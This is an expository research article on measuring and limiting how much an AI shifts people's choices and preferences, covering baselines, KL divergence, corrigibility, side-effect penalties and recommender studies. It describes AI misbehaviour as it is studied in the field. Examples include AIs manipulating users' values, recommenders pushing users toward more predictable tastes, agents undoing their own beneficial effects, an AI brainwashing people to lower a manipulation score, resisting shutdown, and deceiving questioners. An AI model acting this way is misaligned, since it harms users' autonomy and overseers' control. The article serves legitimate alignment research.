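# Quantitative limits on how much an AI may shift human choices

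## What it means to shift a choice, and why no AI can avoid it

A quantitative limit on AI influence allows an AI system to change what people choose, but only up to a stated, measurable amount. Such limits have been proposed as a substitute for a simpler and stricter rule that an AI should leave people's choices entirely to them. The stricter rule has appeal. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 free-text answers in which people from 75 countries described how an AI should behave. Without being asked about influence, 18% opposed an AI that tries to influence its users, though the paper also counts complaints about bias in this category. Only truthfulness, at 49%, was mentioned by more than a quarter of respondents. AI companies make similar promises. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), a study of whether AI systems play down their makers' controversies,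 quotes one company's policy that its assistant should support users' explorations "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions".

The word "attempting" limits that policy to what the assistant tries to do. A company can perhaps train an assistant not to try to change anyone's mind, but the assistant could still change what people decide. Stating this precisely requires a few terms.

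### Choice distributions and the distance between them

Suppose a person has to pick one of two job offers, A and B. Without an AI's influence, they would pick A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The probabilities of picking each available option make up the person's choice distribution, and the distribution without the AI's influence is the baseline. After a conversation with an AI, the person picks A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The shift is the difference between this new distribution and the baseline.

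One way to turn that difference into a single number is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With only two options, it is the change in the probability of either one, so here it is 0.1. With more options, it is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. If a hundred people in this position talked to the AI, about 70 would take job A instead of about 60, so the conversations must have altered at least ten decisions. They could have altered more, because total variation distance measures only the net movement. For example, twenty people could have moved from B to A while ten moved the other way.

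Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the probabilities as ratios. Write p for the baseline probability of each option and q for its probability after the conversation. The divergence is the sum over the options of q ln(q/p):

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) ≈ 0.108 − 0.086 ≈ 0.02 nats.

A nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm, equal to about 1.44 bits. The result measures how much evidence one choice gives, on average, that the person talked to the AI. At roughly 0.02 nats per choice, an observer who saw only the choices would need more than forty of them to collect one nat, which would typically multiply the odds that the person talked to the AI by about 2.7. The influence in the example would therefore be very hard to detect from outside.

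The two measures can disagree about which influences are large. If an AI raises the probability that a person chooses an unlikely option from 0.01 to 0.11, the total variation distance is again 0.1. But the KL divergence is about 0.17 nats, nearly eight times as much as in the job-offer example, because the option has become eleven times as likely. Someone who mainly fears that an AI will talk people into things they would hardly ever do has a reason to prefer KL divergence. KL divergence also adds up over successive steps, so ten decisions like the one about the job offers come to about 0.2 nats.

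### Why the shift cannot always be zero

The argument against a rule of zero influence is that whatever an AI does when a person turns to it will influence that person. If it answers, the answer changes what the person knows or attends to, and it must have some order and wording, which also affect choices. If it first asks what the person wants, the question partly shapes what they want. If it stays silent, the silence also has effects. Each of these premises needs testing, because each is true in a weaker form than is usually stated.

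An AI may leave a particular choice unchanged, but to help people make choices at all, it must be able to shift some of them. Information helps with a decision only if some answer the AI might have given would have led the person to choose differently. If someone would pick job A whatever the reply, the consultation was useless for that choice, though it may have been useful for something else. An average can hide this influence. A commuter might carry an umbrella on half of all days with or without a weather forecast, even though the forecast, when there is one, determines which days those are.

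The premise about order and wording comes from an older debate over "nudges", small changes to the setting of a choice that steer people without removing options. Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, discuss the standard example, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made famous. Carolyn runs school cafeterias and knows that students tend to take the food they notice most. She may arrange the food for profit, for health or at random, but any arrangement will influence what the students eat. Ivanković and Moles argue that she can still avoid paternalism, by declining to pursue the students' welfare, and that she can avoid nudging too. Nobody can avoid the setting having some influence, but they call this claim trivially true. An AI that lists three hotels is in Carolyn's position, because one of the hotels must come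 first.

The effect of coming first may be slight. In the shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), one in five products was sponsored, so random picking would have led to a sponsored choice 20% of the time. The rate was 26.8% with a chat agent that only placed the sponsored products first and 22.4% with a search interface, a difference that was not statistically significant. Position may still have had some effect, because the chat agent's 95% confidence interval, 22.5% to 31.2%, lies entirely above 20%. Among the human participants in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), changing the order of the options moved choices by 4 percentage points, which could be chance, while a verbal nudge moved them by 9.9 points, which probably was not. An AI has to present options in some order, but wording seems to influence choices more than order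 does.

An AI could shuffle its lists so that, across many users, no hotel would gain from its position. Defenders of randomising call it neutral in this sense. But each user would still see one particular order, and many features of an answer cannot easily be shuffled. Ivanković and Moles mention a doctor who must frame the odds somehow when explaining a treatment. People judge a treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the two figures are equivalent.

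An AI can sometimes avoid shifting a choice by asking people what they want and then serving that. *Beyond expert users* (2026) distinguishes product features by what people need to form a preference about them. For price or size, a question is enough, because people already know what they want. They can judge other features only by reacting to something concrete, so the agent's choice of examples determines which preferences they form at all. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) takes the same view of the suggestions made by a tool that helps people describe the feed they would like to see, and recommends presenting those suggestions as provisional. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and treats every attempt to elicit preferences as an intervention in how they form.

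Merely asking people about a behaviour can also change what they later do, though for most adults the effect appears to be tiny. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) pooled 116 published tests in which researchers asked people whether they intended or expected to do something, then compared their behaviour with that of people who were not asked. The average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. For a behaviour that half of people engage in, a common conversion makes this a rise from 50% to roughly 60%, about as large as the shift in the job example. That estimate is probably too high for most settings. A later review confined to health, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an effect of 0.14 standard deviations among students and 0.05 among everyone else. The latter corresponds to a rise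 from 50% to about 52%.

An AI that withholds advice can still affect people's later choices. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser commented on every decision for one group, but for the other it showed only "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice under the same rules, all of it sound. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, the earlier silences raised the share who switched to the recommended option from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, the share went from 73.4% to 68.1%, a fall that could be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant. The likely explanation is that confident people find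 it tiring to keep weighing an adviser's opinion against their own, and are more open to it when it comes less often.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of silence from the effect of the instructions, however, because the second group had also read that the AI would advise only when its input would help, which gave them a reason for its silences. It also measures how silence affected later choices, not the choice on which the AI was silent. The argument about that choice is more philosophical. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger, and that refusing to answer can do harm, for instance by keeping members of a minority from learning their rights. Whether silence shifts a choice also depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is an AI that says nothing, silence has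 zero effect by definition, but compared with a world in which the person had asked a knowledgeable friend instead, it may shift the choice a good deal.

So the argument establishes that an AI that helps at all with choices will shift some of them, not that every contact with an AI changes every choice. An AI that always refuses can be sure of a zero shift only if the baseline is its own silence. Kanwal and Tran call preventing AI systems from influencing preferences "an implausible goal". Fisher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about political neutrality, and their remedy borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

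### Changing a decision and changing what someone wants

The shift from 0.6 to 0.7 concerned one decision. The person may want the same things from a job as before, and have learned only that offer A comes with a shorter commute. An AI can also change what the person wants from a job. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, insist on distinguishing changes in behaviour from changes in preferences, but argue that one leads to the other. Preferences guide behaviour, but behaviour also creates preferences, because people come to like what they are used to doing. Recommendations that each change only one evening's film may, over enough evenings, change the viewer's taste.

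The distinction matters for measurement because lasting changes in what people want, or preference drift, change the baseline. Suppose a person would once have chosen A with probability 0.6 but, after a year of conversations with an AI, would choose it unaided with probability 0.9. Comparing their choice this week with what they would choose alone this week would miss this increase.

Not all preference change is bad. Franklin and colleagues separate permissible change from manipulation by looking at people's preferences about their own preferences (a smoker may want not to want cigarettes) and their preferences about how their wants come about. Deliberate learning passes the second test and induced addiction does not. This distinction is hard to turn into a rule an AI can follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the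 example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. She later tells it to forget all that and order her a burger, and both requests are her own. It may also be easier for an assistant that aims at her future satisfaction to soothe her worries about health than to keep her to the diet, which would leave her truly satisfied with a way of living that would have horrified her at the start. The paper compares eight formal accounts of what it would mean to serve a person whose preferences change. All of them either reward some influence that people would not want or are so cautious that, in many settings, the only acceptable option is to do nothing.

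### Armstrong's valet

A thought experiment from 2018 combines these difficulties. It comes from a debate on corrigibility, a property some AI safety researchers hope to build into AI systems, which roughly means being helpful to users while keeping them in control. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who wants to divide his money among his grandnephews. Before writing his will, he asks his valet to bring the family photo albums, but he will not have time to look through them all. By putting flattering or unflattering pictures of one grandnephew on top, the valet can influence the old man's memories and therefore his will.

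Suppose, using invented numbers, that the billionaire would leave the largest share to a nephew called Tom with probability 0.5 after seeing a fair selection of photographs, but with probability 0.2 if Tom's worst moments were on top. The total variation distance, which measures the degree of the shift, is 0.3. It is obvious which selection is dishonest, and Armstrong agrees that this case is easy. The honest valet brings a representative selection or, better, asks what the billionaire wants to base the decision on and chooses photographs accordingly.

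Then the billionaire says that he cares only about kindness. The valet knows that he also values flattery, and would admit it with some gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? If he won't admit it, should the photographs still reflect it? If only underhand methods would get him to admit it, are they allowed? In another version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but is wrong about what he was like then. Each way of settling these questions gives a different "fair" selection of photographs, and so a different baseline. Nor can the valet avoid influencing the choice by bringing in every album, because the old man will tire before the end and the order of the pile will determine which photographs he sees.

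The charity variant is harder still. Here the billionaire wants to give his money to a good cause but has only vague ideas of what makes one good, so he asks the valet to teach him the criteria and then help him choose. The valet could dwell on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, steer him towards animals or health or development, or play his own community up or down. All of this would fit the billionaire's half-formed values. One could at least ask how he would have written his will after a fair look at the albums, but with the charity there may be no settled choice distribution to depart from until somebody has taught him something, and that teaching is the influence in question. Armstrong concludes that one has to judge the valet by outcome, comparing what the billionaire ends up believing and valuing with some ideal version of what he should. That requires an account of his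 true values, which corrigibility was supposed to let designers put off. Armstrong grants that weaker forms of corrigibility may still help along the way.

If a designer keeps the strict rule and attaches a heavy fixed penalty to any manipulation, meaning any change to a person's values, almost every action will incur the penalty, because almost every action has some tiny chance of changing somebody's values. Even a remark about the weather might do so once in a billion conversations. If any chance above zero triggers the penalty, a harmless remark is penalized as heavily as brainwashing, and the penalty can't help an AI choose between them. If the designer exempts doing nothing, the AI will do nothing. The penalty therefore has to grow with the size of the influence. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, uses a crude version of such a scale.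 An assistant loses eight points for making an important decision on the user's behalf or pushing hard for one option, four for subtle steering such as biased framing, and two for failing to say that the decision is up to the user.

### Intent or amount

Many researchers would object that influence is wrong because of its kind or purpose, not its size, and that a large honest influence may be better than a small sly one. A doctor who reports a bad test result may raise the probability that a patient accepts surgery from 0.1 to 0.95, and nobody objects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or degrades a person's capacity to reason, and contrasts it with persuasion by reasons and evidence. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, argues that the difference depends on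 whose interests the influence serves, and infers that detecting influence is not enough to identify manipulation.

Two replies to Armstrong's essay apply this thought to the valet. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed looking at what the AI is trying to do. He would not want his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation, so he can ask it what it is trying to achieve. If it admits to such an aim, he can tell it to stop. If it lies, further questions are likely to reveal inconsistencies, and an AI that lies consistently through all of them must be doing something far more brazen than nudging. A series of such tests might separate AIs that are behaving well from those engaged in elaborate deception, with few unclear cases in between. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that almost anything the valet might do in the charity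 case is acceptable so long as he has no ulterior motive. Shah thinks it is wrong for the valet to steer the billionaire towards administrative costs to make his own work easier, but fine to do so because the billionaire is frugal. It would be better still to lay out the ways the billionaire could be convinced and ask which of them he would endorse.

Armstrong thought Christiano's version of corrigibility was better than any he had seen, but he still had doubts. It gives little help when the AI has to work out the person's preferences, as with the charities. It also relies heavily on the AI's answers being informative, and a truthful answer can mislead. If asked what he is trying to achieve, the valet could truthfully say that he is helping his employer to write his will to the best of his abilities. The essay had also argued that an AI could probably learn to avoid a list of forbidden techniques,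 such as threats, tricks and slanted information, but that the list would not protect people if the AI could bring anyone to any conclusion through a gentle and enjoyable hour of talk.

The better objection to Shah is that good motives do not prevent bad influence. Wei Dai, a third participant in the exchange, described an AI that sincerely wants to help with a moral question but gives some types of argument too much weight. This AI would pass a test of intent, but a user could question it at length, receive honest answers throughout and still end up convinced of something false. Dai feared that such errors could snowball.

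The nudge debate supplies another reason for doubt. Ivanković and Moles compare Carolyn with her equally knowledgeable successor, James, who finds an accidental layout almost identical to hers and leaves it alone, knowing what it will lead people to eat. They see no significant moral difference between the two. When someone can reliably predict the effect of each available arrangement, it matters much less whether they intend that effect or merely foresee it. An AI that can predict how each possible answer will affect its user is more like Carolyn and James than like a clumsy beginner, so "it wasn't trying to" is a weak defence for it. However, their argument doesn't support judging influence by its amount alone. They think what remains to be judged is what the influence steers people towards, which a distance between two distributions doesn't measure.

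The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Fisher and colleagues note that influence is hard to judge by intent, which no one can fully discern, or by consequences, which are uncertain. It seems most reasonable to use intent and method to judge whether an influence is wrong, and to use amount to judge how much of a person's conduct an AI is in effect directing, legitimately or not. One can estimate the amount from what people choose, without knowing the AI's motives. A limit on amount could therefore apply to a well-meaning but mistaken adviser who would pass a test of intent. It would also apply to the doctor with the test result, unless the rule makes an exception for her.

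A rule of that kind must specify several things that a ban on influence could omit. It needs a baseline, and the charity case shows that one may not be readily available. It needs a quantity to measure, and the choice matters because two measures can rank the same influences differently. It needs a limit, and a reason why a shift of 0.1 is acceptable but one of 0.2 is not. It also needs to account for accumulation. A shift of 0.1 in one person's choice of job is small, but the same shift in a million people sends 100,000 more of them to employer A.

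## The comparison case: what the person would have chosen otherwise

The measured size of an AI's influence depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman who has used an AI assistant for a year asks it about two job offers and then picks job A with probability 0.7. A year ago she would have picked A with probability 0.5, so the shift is 0.2. If she had lived through the same year without the AI, she would now pick A with probability 0.6, so the shift is 0.1. With advice from a good careers adviser, she would have picked A with probability 0.75, so by that comparison the AI has moved her 0.05 away from A. If the AI had failed to answer today, she would have picked A with probability 0.68, because the year's conversations had already had most of their effect, so the shift is 0.02. The AI would exceed a limit of 0.1 under the first baseline but not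 under the other three.

A baseline is fixed if designers set it once, when the AI starts work, and measure everything that follows against it. It is moving if they reset it at every step to the person's current state. In the example, the woman's preferences of a year ago and her year without the AI are fixed baselines, and the case where the AI doesn't answer today is a moving one. The careers adviser is a fixed baseline if she replaces the AI for the whole year and a moving one if she replaces it for one question. A fixed baseline can still describe a person who changes, since a year without the AI would have changed the woman too. But it never includes the AI's past influence, which a moving baseline takes in at each reset.

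### Fixed baselines

Much of the thinking about baselines comes from research on side effects, which looks for ways to stop an AI agent from disrupting its surroundings while it does its job. The simplest fixed baseline in that research is the state of the world at the start. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tests this baseline in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent's task has nothing to do with the sushi. Eating is irreversible, so an agent that loses points for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. An AI that had to keep a person's preferences as they were at the start would have a similar incentive to interfere when the person changed for reasons of their own, such as having a child.

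Judging everything by a person's initial preferences causes trouble even if the AI leaves other influences alone. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when he first uses a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that served those initial preferences would encourage the patterns, although Charlie might have come to question them. This standard also doesn't guarantee that the AI will leave preferences unchanged. Derek, another of their examples, wants above all to be a poet. Judged by his initial preferences, an AI should push him into that life, even though he will hate it once he is in it.

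The other main fixed baseline is an AI that does nothing from the start. This baseline removes the incentive to interfere, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. But doing nothing is not always harmless or even well defined. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI driving a car on a motorway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. The paper also distinguishes an AI that sits idle from one that was never deployed, because an agent's mere presence can influence what happens.

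This baseline also gives an agent a reason to undo its own good work, which the side-effects literature calls offsetting. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the do-nothing baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that such an agent has reason to reverse its earlier actions even if doing so causes harm.

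### A formula for manipulation

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the do-nothing baseline to human values. He was trying to describe mathematically an AI whose only goal is corrigibility, and such an AI must not gain its users' approval by changing what they value. His formula compares the AI's actual behaviour with a "null policy", under which it does nothing:

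manipulation = (1 + loss of empowerment) / similarity − 1.

The loss of empowerment is how much the AI reduces the person's power over outcomes, relative to the null policy. It is zero if the AI leaves that power unchanged or increases it. Similarity compares two probability distributions over what the person values, one with the AI acting as it does and one under the null policy. It is 1 when the distributions are identical and approaches 0 as their overlap disappears. Harms suggests exp(−KL) as one possible function for similarity, where KL is the KL divergence between the two distributions. An AI that changes nothing has a loss of 0 and a similarity of 1, so it scores (1 + 0)/1 − 1 = 0.

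Suppose that a person would come to care more about family than career with probability 0.6 without the AI and 0.7 with it, and that the person loses no power. The KL divergence is 0.0216 nats, as in the job-offer example, so similarity is exp(−0.0216) ≈ 0.979, and manipulation is 1/0.979 − 1 ≈ 0.02. When the person loses no power, the formula reduces to exp(KL) − 1, which is almost the same as the KL divergence for small shifts but grows much faster for large ones and has no upper limit.

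A loss of power raises the score even if the person's values stay the same, so the formula would count robbery as manipulation. How much the score rises depends on the units used to measure power. Harms later abandoned the formalism because of a flaw in its measure of power. The objections to its other half, the comparison of values, do not depend on that flaw, and most apply to any measure with a do-nothing baseline.

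The most familiar objection is that the formula treats the effects of teaching like any other change, even when the person welcomes them. For example, an AI may change someone's values by discussing the history of philosophy with them. Harms agrees and says he knows of no better formalism. A limit, unlike a ban, allows some teaching, but it allows a tutor no more influence than a propagandist, and a good tutor would reach the limit sooner than a bad one.

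The formula also penalizes an AI for protecting people from other manipulators. Suppose a cult is recruiting a man who would adopt its values with probability 0.9 without the AI, but only 0.1 after the AI warns him. The KL divergence is then about 1.76 nats and the manipulation score about 4.8, more than 200 times the score in the family example. To keep its score low, the AI would have to let the cult continue. Harms thinks that the AI also could not let the man defend himself with general tools it had given him, and that in an extreme case it might convert him on the cult's behalf, because the baseline is a man whom the cult has converted.

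A similar problem arises when the AI itself has caused a person to grow. If years of conversation have made someone more generous than they would otherwise have been, the difference keeps adding to the AI's score. The AI can lower the score by making the person selfish again, which is like returning the vase to the belt. Harms accepts that his formula might lead an AI to brainwash people into unlearning what it had taught them.

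The last objection is that if an AI did nothing, its owners would presumably switch it off and build another. If the second AI then changed their values, those changed values would become the baseline, and the first AI would have a reason to bring about the same change itself. If the second AI used the same formula, it would in turn have a reason to imitate its own imagined replacement. A designer could stipulate that nobody ever replaces the idle AI, but the baseline would then describe a world that nobody expects, and it is hard to say what people in it would come to value.

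### Resetting the baseline at every moment

Harms answers several of these objections by shortening the period of comparison. Harms imagines an AI that has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance each minute of freezing for that minute, and otherwise acts normally. The baseline is what the person would value if the AI had just frozen, which is roughly what they value now. The baseline moves, since the next minute's comparison starts from the person as they are by then.

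With this change, the comparison no longer includes a replacement AI, because nobody would build one during a one-minute pause. The change also removes the incentive to undo growth, since whatever the person learned last year is already part of the baseline. And it lets the AI do much more to protect people. In Harms's example, an AI builds someone a secure fortress on request. Over many years, the person's values may end up far from those of someone without the fortress, but at each minute they are nearly the same whether or not the AI freezes. The protection is weaker at a decisive moment. If the man in the earlier example is about to join the cult and one sentence from the AI would stop him, the difference between speaking and freezing is large.

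Teaching still counts as manipulation, though only one minute's worth at a time. Harms admits that the AI also needs at least a rough model of the person's values to avoid disturbing them, although he had hoped that corrigibility would spare designers from specifying human values in advance. And a moving baseline misses small influences that add up.

The side-effects researchers had already found that baselines of this kind can miss delayed effects. Their version, the stepwise inaction baseline, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, it removed both interference and offsetting. But if the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The baseline could also miss the effect of an AI recommending a book that changes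 its reader over the following month. The remedy is to project what would happen with and without the latest action, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards in either case. For the book, this means predicting the reader's values a month ahead, with and without the recommendation, which is much harder than describing what the reader values now.

Even with such projections, a moving baseline gives an AI no credit for offsetting its own influence. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that could knock over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it.

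Advisers face the same problem. Suppose an AI is advising the billionaire who wants to give to charity. It first explains the case for animal charities, which raises the probability that he cares most about animals from 0.5 to 0.7, and then explains the case for health charities, which brings it back to 0.5. Measured against a fixed baseline of 0.5, the AI's net shift is zero. With a moving baseline, Harms's formula gives about 0.09 for each explanation, or 0.18 in total. An AI could keep its total to about 0.09 by presenting only one side.

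With a fixed baseline, an AI may offset any of its effects, even by erasing what a person has learned. A moving baseline discourages all offsetting, including what is needed to keep advice balanced. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) suggests keeping the fixed baseline and rewarding the agent for the effects its task is meant to have. If the reward depends on the vase being whole, the agent has no reason to put it back on the belt. Similarly, designers could reward an AI tutor for what its pupils have learned.

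Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harmful side effects, that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent that keeps collecting rewards has a reason to resist being switched off. A further difficulty with conversation is that someone has to say in advance which changes it is meant to produce. The billionaire cannot, because he is asking the AI to teach him what a good cause is.

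### Natural change and "safe shifts"

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied the programs that choose which videos or posts people see. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, so a system that maximises engagement over a long period has an incentive to move its users towards the easier ones. They propose that designers list some preference changes they trust, called "safe shifts", and penalise the system more the further its users' preferences depart from them. The safe shifts define a trust region within which designers treat the system's behaviour as safe, without having to decide which changes are good. The drawback is that this method also penalises harmless changes that nobody thought to list.

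The paper offers two candidates for the comparison case. The first, which it calls very crude, is that the user's initial preferences don't change. The second is how those preferences would change "naturally". Ideally this would mean the preferences of someone who could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such person exists, so the paper substitutes a user who sees a random selection of content.

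To penalise a shift in preferences, designers have to predict it, but nobody can observe preferences directly. The researchers therefore start with records of what earlier systems showed people and what those people chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. The researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, use it to predict the user's next choice from that estimate, and train the network until its predictions fit the records. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it select some items, draw a simulated choice from the model, add that choice to the history and repeat.

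The distance from a safe shift depends on how well the items a user picks suit two sets of preferences: those the user has actually developed and those the user would have had under the safe shift. Suppose a system has shown a man little except boxing videos, and he now loves them but would have found them dull after a year of random videos. The gap between how he would rate the boxing videos in each case measures how far the system has moved him.

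The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes they could know exactly. The users started with similar tastes but would choose more predictably if those tastes changed in certain ways, so a recommender could gain by changing them. One recommender was myopic, maximising only immediate engagement. Another maximised engagement over a long horizon, and a third did the same but with penalties for leaving the trust region.

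| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with initial preferences | Fit with natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(The totals differ slightly from the sums of the rounded figures.) By total score, the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the myopic one, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised recommender unsurprisingly scored highest, because the researchers had trained it to maximise the same three quantities. The more informative result is that its users' engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-horizon system, which gives some idea of how much engagement a company might lose by adopting such a limit.

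The method also worked when the recommenders trained only on the learned model of users, as they would have to in practice. When tested on the true simulated users, the penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The learned model had estimated the unpenalised system's score at 7.17, more than twice the real figure, but still ranked the two systems correctly.

A random recommender is a questionable stand-in for natural change. In the simulation, it also moved users' tastes, roughly in the opposite direction from the other systems. A random selection also reflects whatever the catalogue contains, so if half the videos promoted gambling, a growing taste for gambling would count as natural. It is hard to see what the equivalent would be for an AI that gives advice, since random answers would help nobody. The researchers warn that their results may not carry over to real people,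 whose preferences change in more complicated ways. They also note that they chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate.

The follow-up has been largely theoretical. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues defined influence on preferences as any difference from how those preferences would probably have developed if the AI had done nothing. They concluded that an AI which judges its actions by people's natural preferences gives up on helping them become better than they would have been anyway, and left analysis with real human data to future work. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces Kanwal and Tran's proposal back to these papers, and observes that personalised assistants target a user's current inferred preferences, which fails to account for how the user changes. Harms's proposal has had even less testing. According to the notes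 to a podcast interview Rob Wiblin recorded with him in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed it.

### A human adviser as the standard

Kanwal and Tran, whose proposal includes a budget for influence, leave the choice of baseline open. They suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings, but that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. Comparing with a human tutor answers much of the objection about teaching, because if a human tutor would have changed a pupil's mind about evolution and an AI tutor does the same, the shift is zero.

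If the baseline is a human adviser, the choice of adviser matters. A pushy salesman as the baseline would permit a pushy AI, and even a good tutor is an awkward baseline for an AI that teaches better. If the tutor would clear up a misconception for 60% of pupils and the AI does so for 80%, the AI has a shift of 0.2 because it is the better teacher. A human baseline has a practical advantage because researchers can observe it by randomly assigning some people to a human adviser and others to the AI. Nobody can observe how an AI user's year would have gone without the AI, although a comparison group can show how such a year affects people on average.

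Kanwal and Tran also argue that a no-intervention baseline is not enough, because an AI may have to intervene to preserve a person's agency when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. The choice of baseline is therefore partly a judgement about which lives and which influences are acceptable, and no measurement can settle it. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues advise designers to be more cautious about letting an AI influence people at all when it is especially hard to say what doing nothing would mean.

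## Measuring influence in bits: the channel from the AI to human choices

All the baselines so far require someone to describe what a person would have chosen in other circumstances. Information theory, the mathematics of communication, seems to avoid this. It treats the AI's message as the input to a channel and the person's choice as the output, and measures how much the choice depends on which message the AI sent. This compares the AI's possible messages with one another, so nobody has to describe what would have happened without the AI.

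### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy is the uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. It is the sum of p log₂(1/p) over the variable's possible values, where p is the probability of each value. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) summarize the relation as "initial uncertainty = information leaked + remaining uncertainty".

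Suppose an AI describes job offers A and B in one of two ways, each equally often. After a message that dwells on A's short commute, people pick A with probability 0.7. After a message that treats the offers evenly, they pick A with probability 0.5. Across both messages the probability is 0.6, which gives the choice an entropy of 0.971 bits. The entropy is 0.881 bits after the commute message and 1 bit after the even-handed one, an average of 0.941. The mutual information between message and choice is therefore

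0.971 − 0.941 ≈ 0.03 bits.

Knowing which message the AI sent removes about 3% of the uncertainty about the choice.

KL divergence gives the same figure, because mutual information is the average divergence between the choice distribution after each message and the choice distribution across all messages. Here the two divergences are 0.031 and 0.029 bits. The baseline for mutual information is therefore people's choices averaged over everything the AI says to them. Researchers can observe this baseline much more easily than the choices people would make without the AI, but it already includes the AI's influence.

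Mutual information can detect influence that doesn't show up in averages. Suppose a forecast predicts rain on half of all days, and a commuter carries an umbrella exactly when it predicts rain. The mutual information between the forecast and the commuter's choice is then one bit.

Channel capacity is the most mutual information a sender could achieve by choosing how often to send each message. With the two job messages, sending them equally often is nearly optimal, so the capacity is also about 0.03 bits. Suppose the AI could also spread a false rumour that employer A is going bankrupt, but never does. The rumour would cut the probability of choosing A to 0.1. The mutual information stays at 0.03 bits, but the capacity rises to 0.30 bits. The AI would reach that capacity by sending the rumour and the commute message about equally often.

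### Influence over a conversation

In a conversation, the AI and the person can influence each other, and mutual information cannot show who influenced whom. For example, an AI might wait for people to announce which job they have chosen and then congratulate them on it. If half choose A and half choose B, the AI's message and the person's choice share one bit of mutual information, even though the AI did not influence anyone's choice.

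Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, takes account of the order of events. It goes through the conversation turn by turn and measures how much the AI's messages so far reduce the uncertainty about the person's next response, given all the person's earlier responses. The total is

Σᵢ I(M₁…Mᵢ ; Cᵢ | C₁…Cᵢ₋₁),

where Mᵢ is the AI's i-th message, Cᵢ is the person's i-th response, I is mutual information and the bar means "given". The congratulating AI scores zero, and the whole bit flows from the person to the AI. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, build on a law that the information flowing in the two directions always adds up to the total mutual information.

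Abel and colleagues study any agent that exchanges signals with its environment. They define plasticity as the capacity to be influenced by what one observes, and empowerment as the capacity to influence what comes next. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. If the agent is a person and the environment is an AI they are talking to, the person's openness to the AI equals the AI's power over the person. A limit on how far an AI could influence someone therefore also limits how much that person could learn from it, at least where the learning affects what they do.

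Transfer entropy, introduced by Thomas Schreiber, measures how much the AI's recent messages improve a prediction of the person's next response, beyond what the person's own recent responses predict. It has a value at each step of a conversation, so it can show when an influence occurred, whereas directed information gives one total for the whole conversation.

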